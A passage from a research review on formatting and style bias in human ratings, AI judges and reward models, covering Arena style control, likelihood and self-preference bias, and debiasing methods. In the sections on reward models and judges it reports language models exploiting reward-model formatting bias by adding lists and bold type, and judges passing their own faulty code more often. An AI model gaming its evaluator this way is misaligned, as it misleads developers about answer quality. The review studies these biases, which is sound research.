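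The formatting-only coefficients add up to 0.211, which would raise the win rate to 55.3%. But longer answers tend to contain more headings and lists, so a regression that leaves out length attributes part of length's influence to formatting.

If the smaller estimate is right, raters could easily over-correct. Formatting adds 1.8 percentage points in the example, so an instruction that lowered the formatted answer's win rate by more than about 3.7 points would create a bias against formatting larger than the one it removed. But the average effect can be small even if formatting has large effects in opposite directions. Voters may strongly prefer lists in instructions and dislike them in a condolence letter, and a single coefficient for lists would average the two.

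Even modest corrections can reorder a ranking when models have similar scores. After LMSYS controlled for length and formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. In a similar comparison by Scale AI, which also controls for loading time, adjusting for markdown alone moved o3 from 9th to 5th, and adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th.

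The coefficients above date from 2024, but LMArena (2025), now Arena, found that style coefficients stayed fairly stable up to July 2025. *RSI Arena* (2026), whose voters also prefer longer and more formatted answers, still compares its coefficients with the 2024 values. It notes that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies the method to a French arena, using five formatting features.

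Arena does not assume that one correction suits every task. In August 2025 it made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking the default for its search leaderboard because, it said, style seemed to affect votes differently there. As of April 2026, it published its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. It has released the code, so outsiders can fit the rankings themselves.

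### What style control misses and what it removes

Suppose a voter picks a neatly formatted answer that wrongly says two medicines are safe to take together over a plain answer that correctly warns against it. Style control gives the first model slightly less credit for the win, because it attributes part of the result to layout. But the voter still believes the wrong answer, and the raw vote still records a preference for it, which a developer passes on by training a new model on the raw votes. The coefficients are also averages over all the votes, so they can't identify who was misled.

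The correction can also take away credit that a model deserves. LMSYS gives the example of a model that works through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes its answer both longer and more likely to be right. The length coefficient then includes some of the value of the reasoning.

Suppose a model's answers are one unit longer than its opponents' on average. On Arena's rating scale, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of winning, a length coefficient of 0.249 adds about 43 points to the model's rating. Style control removes roughly that much whether the extra length is padding or explanation. If half of length's influence came from useful explanation, the model would lose about 22 points it deserved.

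A correction for tone would also discount wins that a model earned by doing what the user wanted, just as a correction for lists does when the user has asked for a list. Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks the very negative answers won more often because some users had asked the chatbot to "roast" them.

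Arena now argues that rewarding style is not wrong in itself, and that the more serious problem is a stylish answer that hides errors. Its factual audit therefore looks for errors directly instead of treating style as a sign of them. The audit does not penalize a correct answer for being well formatted, but it may miss a weak argument in a smoothly written answer because it covers only claims that software can verify on the web.

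## Reducing formatting bias in reward models and AI judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers also use models to evaluate answers. An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer or pick the better of two. A reward model is trained on human comparisons to score answers, and developers use its scores to train other language models. Both tend to favour formatted answers.

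Most remedies for fluency effects in people act on how a person experiences, attributes or interprets ease of processing. Whether the same remedies should work on a model depends partly on whether the model has anything like ease of processing.

### The nearest thing to ease in a model

A language model receives text as tokens, so the text can't be faint or blurred, and bold type appears as asterisks around a word. The model also does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it reads, whether the passage is clear or muddled.

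But some texts are much more predictable to a model than others. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and researchers summarise these probabilities as perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$th of $T$ tokens. If a model gave every token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity would be 10. Text with low perplexity resembles what the model would have written. People also find familiar wording easier to read, so perplexity is the closest measurable counterpart to ease, and it can matter even if the model doesn't feel anything.

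Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether AI judges overrate likely text, which they call likelihood bias. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B grade texts that people had already graded. Some were sentences describing a set of data, and others were corrections of ungrammatical sentences. For each text $t$, they subtracted the human score from the judge's score, then correlated the difference with the text's log-probability:

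$$\text{BiasScore}=\rho\big(\log P(t),\ \text{Score}_{\text{judge}}(t)-\text{Score}_{\text{human}}(t)\big)$$

A score of zero means no likelihood bias. The overall score was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2 on the data descriptions, and 0.43 and 0.21 on the corrections. GPT-3.5 showed more bias when grading descriptions for relevance (0.43) than for fluency (0.26). That makes sense, because likelihood is reasonable evidence of fluency but much weaker evidence that a sentence matches the data.

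These scores may partly reflect length. The log-probability of a whole text falls with every token added, so shorter texts tend to have higher likelihoods. Ohi and colleagues also had to use Llama 2's probabilities in place of GPT-3.5's, which were not available.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used perplexity to explain why judges often favour their own answers. They compared models' choices with people's votes in Chatbot Arena. Of the six models in the main perplexity analysis, four favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, and to a similar degree whether or not they had written one of the answers. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges favour their own answers because those answers are familiar.

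Later results fit the familiarity explanation less well. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether answers met specific requirements. If familiarity explained self-preference, judges should treat their own answers like anyone else's when both have low perplexity. But even in the lowest-perplexity quarter, judges passed their own faulty code about 1.5 times as often as faulty code from unrelated models. The ratio was only 1.03 for medical answers, and a test of following simple instructions showed no clear self-preference.

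*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that the difference in perplexity between two answers correlated only modestly with a judge's choice, at about −0.3 to −0.4. The judge also tended to favour English answers over Chinese ones when the difference in perplexity was the same.

Likelihood therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of what judges favour. The evidence is also correlational, and does not show that a judge uses likelihood the way people use ease. In the weather study, a remark about the rain stopped students from treating their mood as evidence. In a comparable test, researchers would tell a judge that a passage sounds familiar only because it quotes a well-known document, then check whether likelihood affected the grade less.

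### Learning to favour formatting from human choices

A reward model can come to favour formatting without anything like ease. For each question $x$, its training data contain an answer $a_w$ that a rater preferred and an answer $a_l$ that the rater rejected. Developers adjust the model's scores, $r$, to reduce the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_w)-r(x,a_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

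The loss falls when the preferred answer scores higher than the rejected one. If preferred answers contain more lists, scoring lists higher will also reduce the loss.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Some of those answers were presumably better in other ways too, but the training loss doesn't separate a list from whatever usually comes with it.

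Even a few comparisons that favour a format can bias a reward model towards it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on data from which they had removed every comparison containing lists. When two answers differed only in whether they had a list, the model scored the one with the list higher 51% of the time. They then added comparisons in which the answer with a list always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data. The new model scored the answer with the list higher 77.5% of the time. Adding the same amount of data favouring bold type raised the rate for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

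AI judges may not simply copy people's tastes. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured emojis and links, but people did not. It is unclear where GPT-4's preferences came from.

Formatting bias can also grow when developers train a language model on a reward model's scores, since adding bold type is easier than improving an explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that this training increased the use of lists and bold. The increase was larger when the language model kept producing new answers for the reward model to score, which let it exploit the bias repeatedly. A bias that barely affects how a reward model ranks answers could therefore noticeably change how a chatbot writes.

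### How much judges favour markdown

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured formatting bias in five AI judges. For each of 50 questions, a language model wrote the same content once in markdown and once in plain prose. The judges compared each pair in both orders and could declare a tie, which was the correct verdict. The bias score is the difference between two rates:

$$b=P(\text{chooses markdown})-P(\text{chooses prose})$$

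A score of 1 means a judge always chose markdown, −1 means it always chose prose, and 0 means it chose each equally often or always declared a tie. To see whether people shared the judges' preference, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions for 30 of the questions.

| Judge | Bias score, all topics | Maths | Creative writing | Chose markdown, 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
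| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |

The two people chose markdown 57% of the time. Soumik concludes that four of the judges are biased because they chose it much more often, while GPT-4o roughly matches human preferences.

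The human figure is an unreliable benchmark. One annotator chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. One of them also knew the purpose of the study, and anyone can recognise markdown. The published margin of error, 13 percentage points, accounts for the limited number of choices (60) but not for the uncertainty in generalising from two people to all readers.

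The judges' figures for the 30 questions may also be unrepresentative. Llama's bias score on these questions was 0.70 (it chose markdown 73% of the time and prose 3%), compared with 0.40 across all the comparisons.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found a much stronger human preference for formatting. They had a language model rewrite answers to 100 ordinary questions with more lists, and three people compared each rewrite with the original. Reward models favoured the rewrite in about 90% of pairs, and the majority of raters favoured it about as often.

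Taking a majority exaggerates people's preferences. If three raters each chose lists 80% of the time, the majority would choose lists in 90% of pairs. But 80% is still far above 57%, perhaps partly because the instructions told raters to pay close attention to both content and formatting. So whether an AI judge favors markdown more than people do depends heavily on which people researchers ask and how they ask them.

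Most of the judges favoured markdown much more for maths than for creative writing, where headings and lists help less. This suggests judges may partly reward useful formatting. But each topic's score is based on only ten questions, and a judge that nearly always picks markdown for maths could still favour it when it hides a mistake.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Soumik compared nine ways of prompting judges or combining their verdicts. Requiring a step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced formatting bias most, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the bias remained, perhaps because the two versions had the same content and the analysis revealed no reason to prefer either.

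Swapping the order of the answers changed the formatting bias by no more than 0.06. Swapping corrects for the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, but it leaves the formatting of both answers unchanged.

A combined prompt, which added a scoring rubric and order swapping to the step-by-step reasoning, lowered the bias slightly for Gemini 2.5 Pro (to 0.74) and Llama (to 0.35) but raised it to 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4. On a separate set of 400 comparisons with human verdicts, the same prompt raised Claude's agreement with people from 58% to 69.5%. A developer who checked only that agreement would have missed that the formatting bias had not fallen.

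Panels of judges may not solve the problem either. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of several judges reduced self-preference, since each judge favours a different model. But four of the five judges here clearly favoured markdown, so a majority vote would favour it too.

Soumik recommends either putting answers in the same format before judging or telling judges to disregard formatting, but none of the nine strategies did either. The experiments date from April to June 2025, and developers have since released newer models, so the scores may not apply to the judges in use now.

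### Telling judges to disregard formatting

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested such an instruction. They gave three judges 500 maths problems, each with a correct solution in plain text and a wrong one with headings, typeset equations and a boxed final answer. In one condition, they warned the judges about formatting bias, told them not to penalise poor presentation and ended with "Judge the MATH, not the presentation". In another, each judge reviewed its first verdict for formatting bias, then decided again. The table converts the published accuracy rates into numbers of wrong choices.

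| Judge | No warning | Warning | Reviewing its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24 | 27 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 44 | 46 | 22 |

The warning didn't help any of the judges, and the increases of two to four errors are too small to show that it hurt them. The judges had little room to improve, because they already chose the right solution more than 90% of the time. The ordinary prompt also told them to focus on correctness and avoid bias, so the warning added only the specific bias to watch for. Some of the remaining errors may have been mistakes in the maths rather than formatting bias. Yin and colleagues would have needed to test the same problems with both solutions in plain text to find out.

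This experiment can't detect over-correction. The plain solution was always right, so a judge that rejected formatted solutions regardless of their correctness would have got a perfect score.

That design may also make reviewing the verdict look more effective than it is. The formatted solution was always wrong, and a judge that checks itself for a preference for formatting has reason to change its verdict only if it chose that solution. When Claude was asked to check for bias in general, with no mention of formatting, it made 13 errors, about the same as with no review. The review that named formatting may have helped by making Claude warier of formatting rather than better at maths.

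A similar warning worked much better against made-up citations, raising accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% for Claude and from 51.0% to 74.8% for Gemma. Judges can therefore respond to a warning, at least when a bias is causing many errors. But the answers with citations were always wrong, so these results can't rule out over-correction either.

Other evidence on instructions is less direct. Zhou and colleagues told judges not to consider the language of an answer, yet most still favoured English answers to English questions. The study had no comparison group of judges without the instruction, so we can't tell whether it reduced the bias. Zhang and colleagues noticed weaker formatting preferences in a dataset where GPT-4 had scored truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately. Scoring specific criteria may reduce the influence of formatting, but the datasets also differed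 in other ways.

Researchers could test the instruction better by running Soumik's matched pairs with and without it. If it worked perfectly, the bias score would fall to about zero, and a negative score would mean the judge had over-corrected. The test should also include pairs in which the formatted answer is right and the plain one is wrong, to check that judges don't reject good answers for looking polished.

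### Separating format from quality in training

Developers can also try to remove the bias from the reward model itself. Zhang and colleagues tested an early method in which the model gives each answer two scores, $r^A$ for quality and $r^D$ for formatting. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer raters preferred:

$$L_R=-\log\sigma\big(r^A(x,a_w)+r^D(x,a_w)-r^A(x,a_l)-r^D(x,a_l)\big)$$

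On its own, this loss would let the model divide the credit between the scores in any way. A second term tells it where the credit for formatting belongs:

$$L_C=\big|\rho(r^A,n)\big|-\rho(r^D,n)$$

Here $n$ is the amount of formatting in each answer, such as the number of list items, and $\rho$ is its correlation with a score across a batch of answers. Reducing $L_C$ pushes the quality score's correlation with formatting towards zero and the formatting score's correlation towards one. The full loss adds $\lambda L_C$, where $\lambda$ is a constant, for the preferred and rejected answers. After training, developers keep the quality score and discard the formatting score, much as style control leaves style out of a ranking.

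The correlation used in the penalty is undefined if no answer in a batch contains bold type, and unstable if only a few do. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped comparisons with the relevant formatting together and skipped the penalty for batches without any. The table compares this version with ordinary training and with deleting every comparison that contained lists or bold. The last two columns show accuracy on comparisons from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

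| Training method | Favours bold | Favours lists | Accuracy, hard chat | Accuracy, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Two scores | 50.5% | 53.0% | 72.8% | 89.7% |
| Deleting comparisons | 49.0% | 52.5% | 64.4% | 81.4% |

Using two scores removed nearly all the preference for formatting without a clear loss of accuracy. Deleting comparisons removed it too, but discarded 57% of the training data and made the model less accurate.

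However, the penalty doesn't distinguish useful formatting from decoration. Suppose that in a batch of answers, those with lists are one point better on average because the lists make instructions easier to follow. If $n$ records only whether an answer has a list, a correlation of zero means that answers with and without lists have the same average quality score. The penalty would then remove the whole one-point difference, even though it reflects better answers. Like style control, the penalty works on averages, so it can miss opposite errors on different kinds of question.

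### Counterfactual pairs

A newer approach changes the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model further on pairs in which the original preferred answer still ranked higher. For lists, this teaches the model that reformatting a worse answer doesn't make it better.

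To measure the results, they used pairs that differed mainly in the feature itself. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the version with the feature higher. *Miscalibration* is the share in which the model disagreed with the majority of human raters:

$$\text{Miscalibration}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|m_i-h_i\big|$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the model favoured the version with the feature in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ is defined the same way for the raters' majority. Training reduced miscalibration by 22.8 percentage points for vague answers and 17.1 for jargon, but miscalibration for lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

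This happened because the reward model had already favored lists about as much as people did, so the training pushed it below the human preference. This is over-correction relative to the raters, although the increase is small for a test with 100 questions. If the raters liked lists partly because easy reading made the answers seem better, a model that favors lists less than they do could be more accurate.

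The correction could easily become too large. If answers with a list win 65.5% of 100 comparisons in which only one answer has a list, adding 31 counterfactual pairs in which the list loses would bring their share of wins down to 50%. Adding more would make lists a sign of a worse answer. Even 31 would be too many if some of the answers with lists deserved to win.

Developers could avoid this by adding formatting to the better answer as often as to the worse one. Formatting in the new pairs would then not indicate which answer is better, however many pairs there were. Developers would still have to decide how much credit useful formatting should get, because balanced pairs teach the model to give it none.

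Rewriting can also change more than the format, for instance by clarifying a muddled answer. *RewardExplainer* (2026) addresses this by keeping a rewritten pair only if an AI judge finds that the original preferred answer is still substantively better and that only the rewritten answer has the unwanted feature. However, a judge that itself favours formatting may reject sound pairs in which the formatting makes the rewritten answer look better than it is.

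*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) adds controlled variations in irrelevant features to the training data of both AI judges and reward models. Its tests also show why researchers should count verdict changes in both directions. Adding irrelevant features to 4,504 comparisons made 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts wrong, but it also made 291 of its wrong verdicts correct. The net loss in accuracy was about two percentage points, so many of the changes may have come from unstable verdicts rather than a consistent bias.

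### Removing the formatting before judging

Instead of changing the evaluator, developers can change what it reads. Suppose a program $N$ turns every answer into plain text before a reward model scores it. If two answers, $a$ and $a'$, differ only in formatting that the program removes, then

$$N(a)=N(a')\quad\Rightarrow\quad r(x,N(a))=r(x,N(a'))$$

The two answers must get the same score, however much the reward model favours formatting. Developers don't need to estimate the size of the bias, so they can't overcorrect for it. The method also works with judges that they can't retrain.

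The guarantee holds only when the plain versions are identical. Each of Soumik's pairs had one answer in prose and one in markdown, with the same content. For such pairs, deleting the markdown symbols or rewriting the answers can distort the comparison, as it can with human raters.

Removing formatting from a reward model's training data does not guarantee that the model will ignore formatting in the answers it scores. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model without any examples of bold type, and it still favoured bold 57.5% of the time. Removing bold type from the scored answers as well would have prevented this.

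Scoring answers as plain text has another drawback when developers use the scores for training. The language model would get no credit for numbering the steps of a repair and no penalty for breaking a short reply into six headed sections. Developers could score presentation separately, as they could with human raters. They would also need to check that the reward model is still accurate on plain text, since it may have learned mostly from formatted answers.

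This method is easier to apply and undo than the training methods, and its effect on formatting is more predictable. Training is more attractive when the right amount of credit for formatting varies by question, but only if the data contain good examples of when formatting helps.

### Which findings about people might apply

Some of the findings from studies of people don't depend on how people process text. For example, giving answers the same format should help any evaluator, and any evaluator can over-correct.

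In the training studies with people, feedback taught participants to take ease as a sign that a statement was false. Ohi and colleagues did something similar with AI judges, showing them eight examples in which likelihood had been especially misleading, along with the scores people had given. For data descriptions, this cut Llama 2's overall likelihood bias from 0.17 to 0.02 and GPT-3.5's from 0.38 to 0.32. The judges may have learned to rely less on likelihood, or to grade more like people. Researchers could try the same with formatting, using some examples in which the plain answer is better and others in which the formatted one is.

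Findings on when to warn people are a poor guide to AI judges. Some warnings help people only if they get them before the material feels easy to process and have attention to spare. An AI judge can receive the same warning with every comparison and doesn't get tired. Timing may still matter for models, but in a different way. Yin and colleagues found that warning judges in advance worked better than a later review for made-up citations, while the review worked better for formatting.

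Explanations that tell people where a feeling comes from are even harder to transfer to AI judges. An instruction to ignore headings could change a judge's verdict just by changing the task, without the judge attributing anything to the headings. So even if the instruction works, that does not show that the judge had been relying on something like ease of processing.

People and models may be most alike in relying less on presentation when they can judge the content themselves. Accuracy questions helped people most with claims they could check, and the judges in Yin and colleagues' experiment were rarely misled when they could work out the answer. Soumik's judges compared versions with the same content and mostly chose the one in markdown. The two judge studies used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would give the same judges increasingly difficult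 maths problems and measure whether formatting affected their choices more as they became less able to solve the problems.
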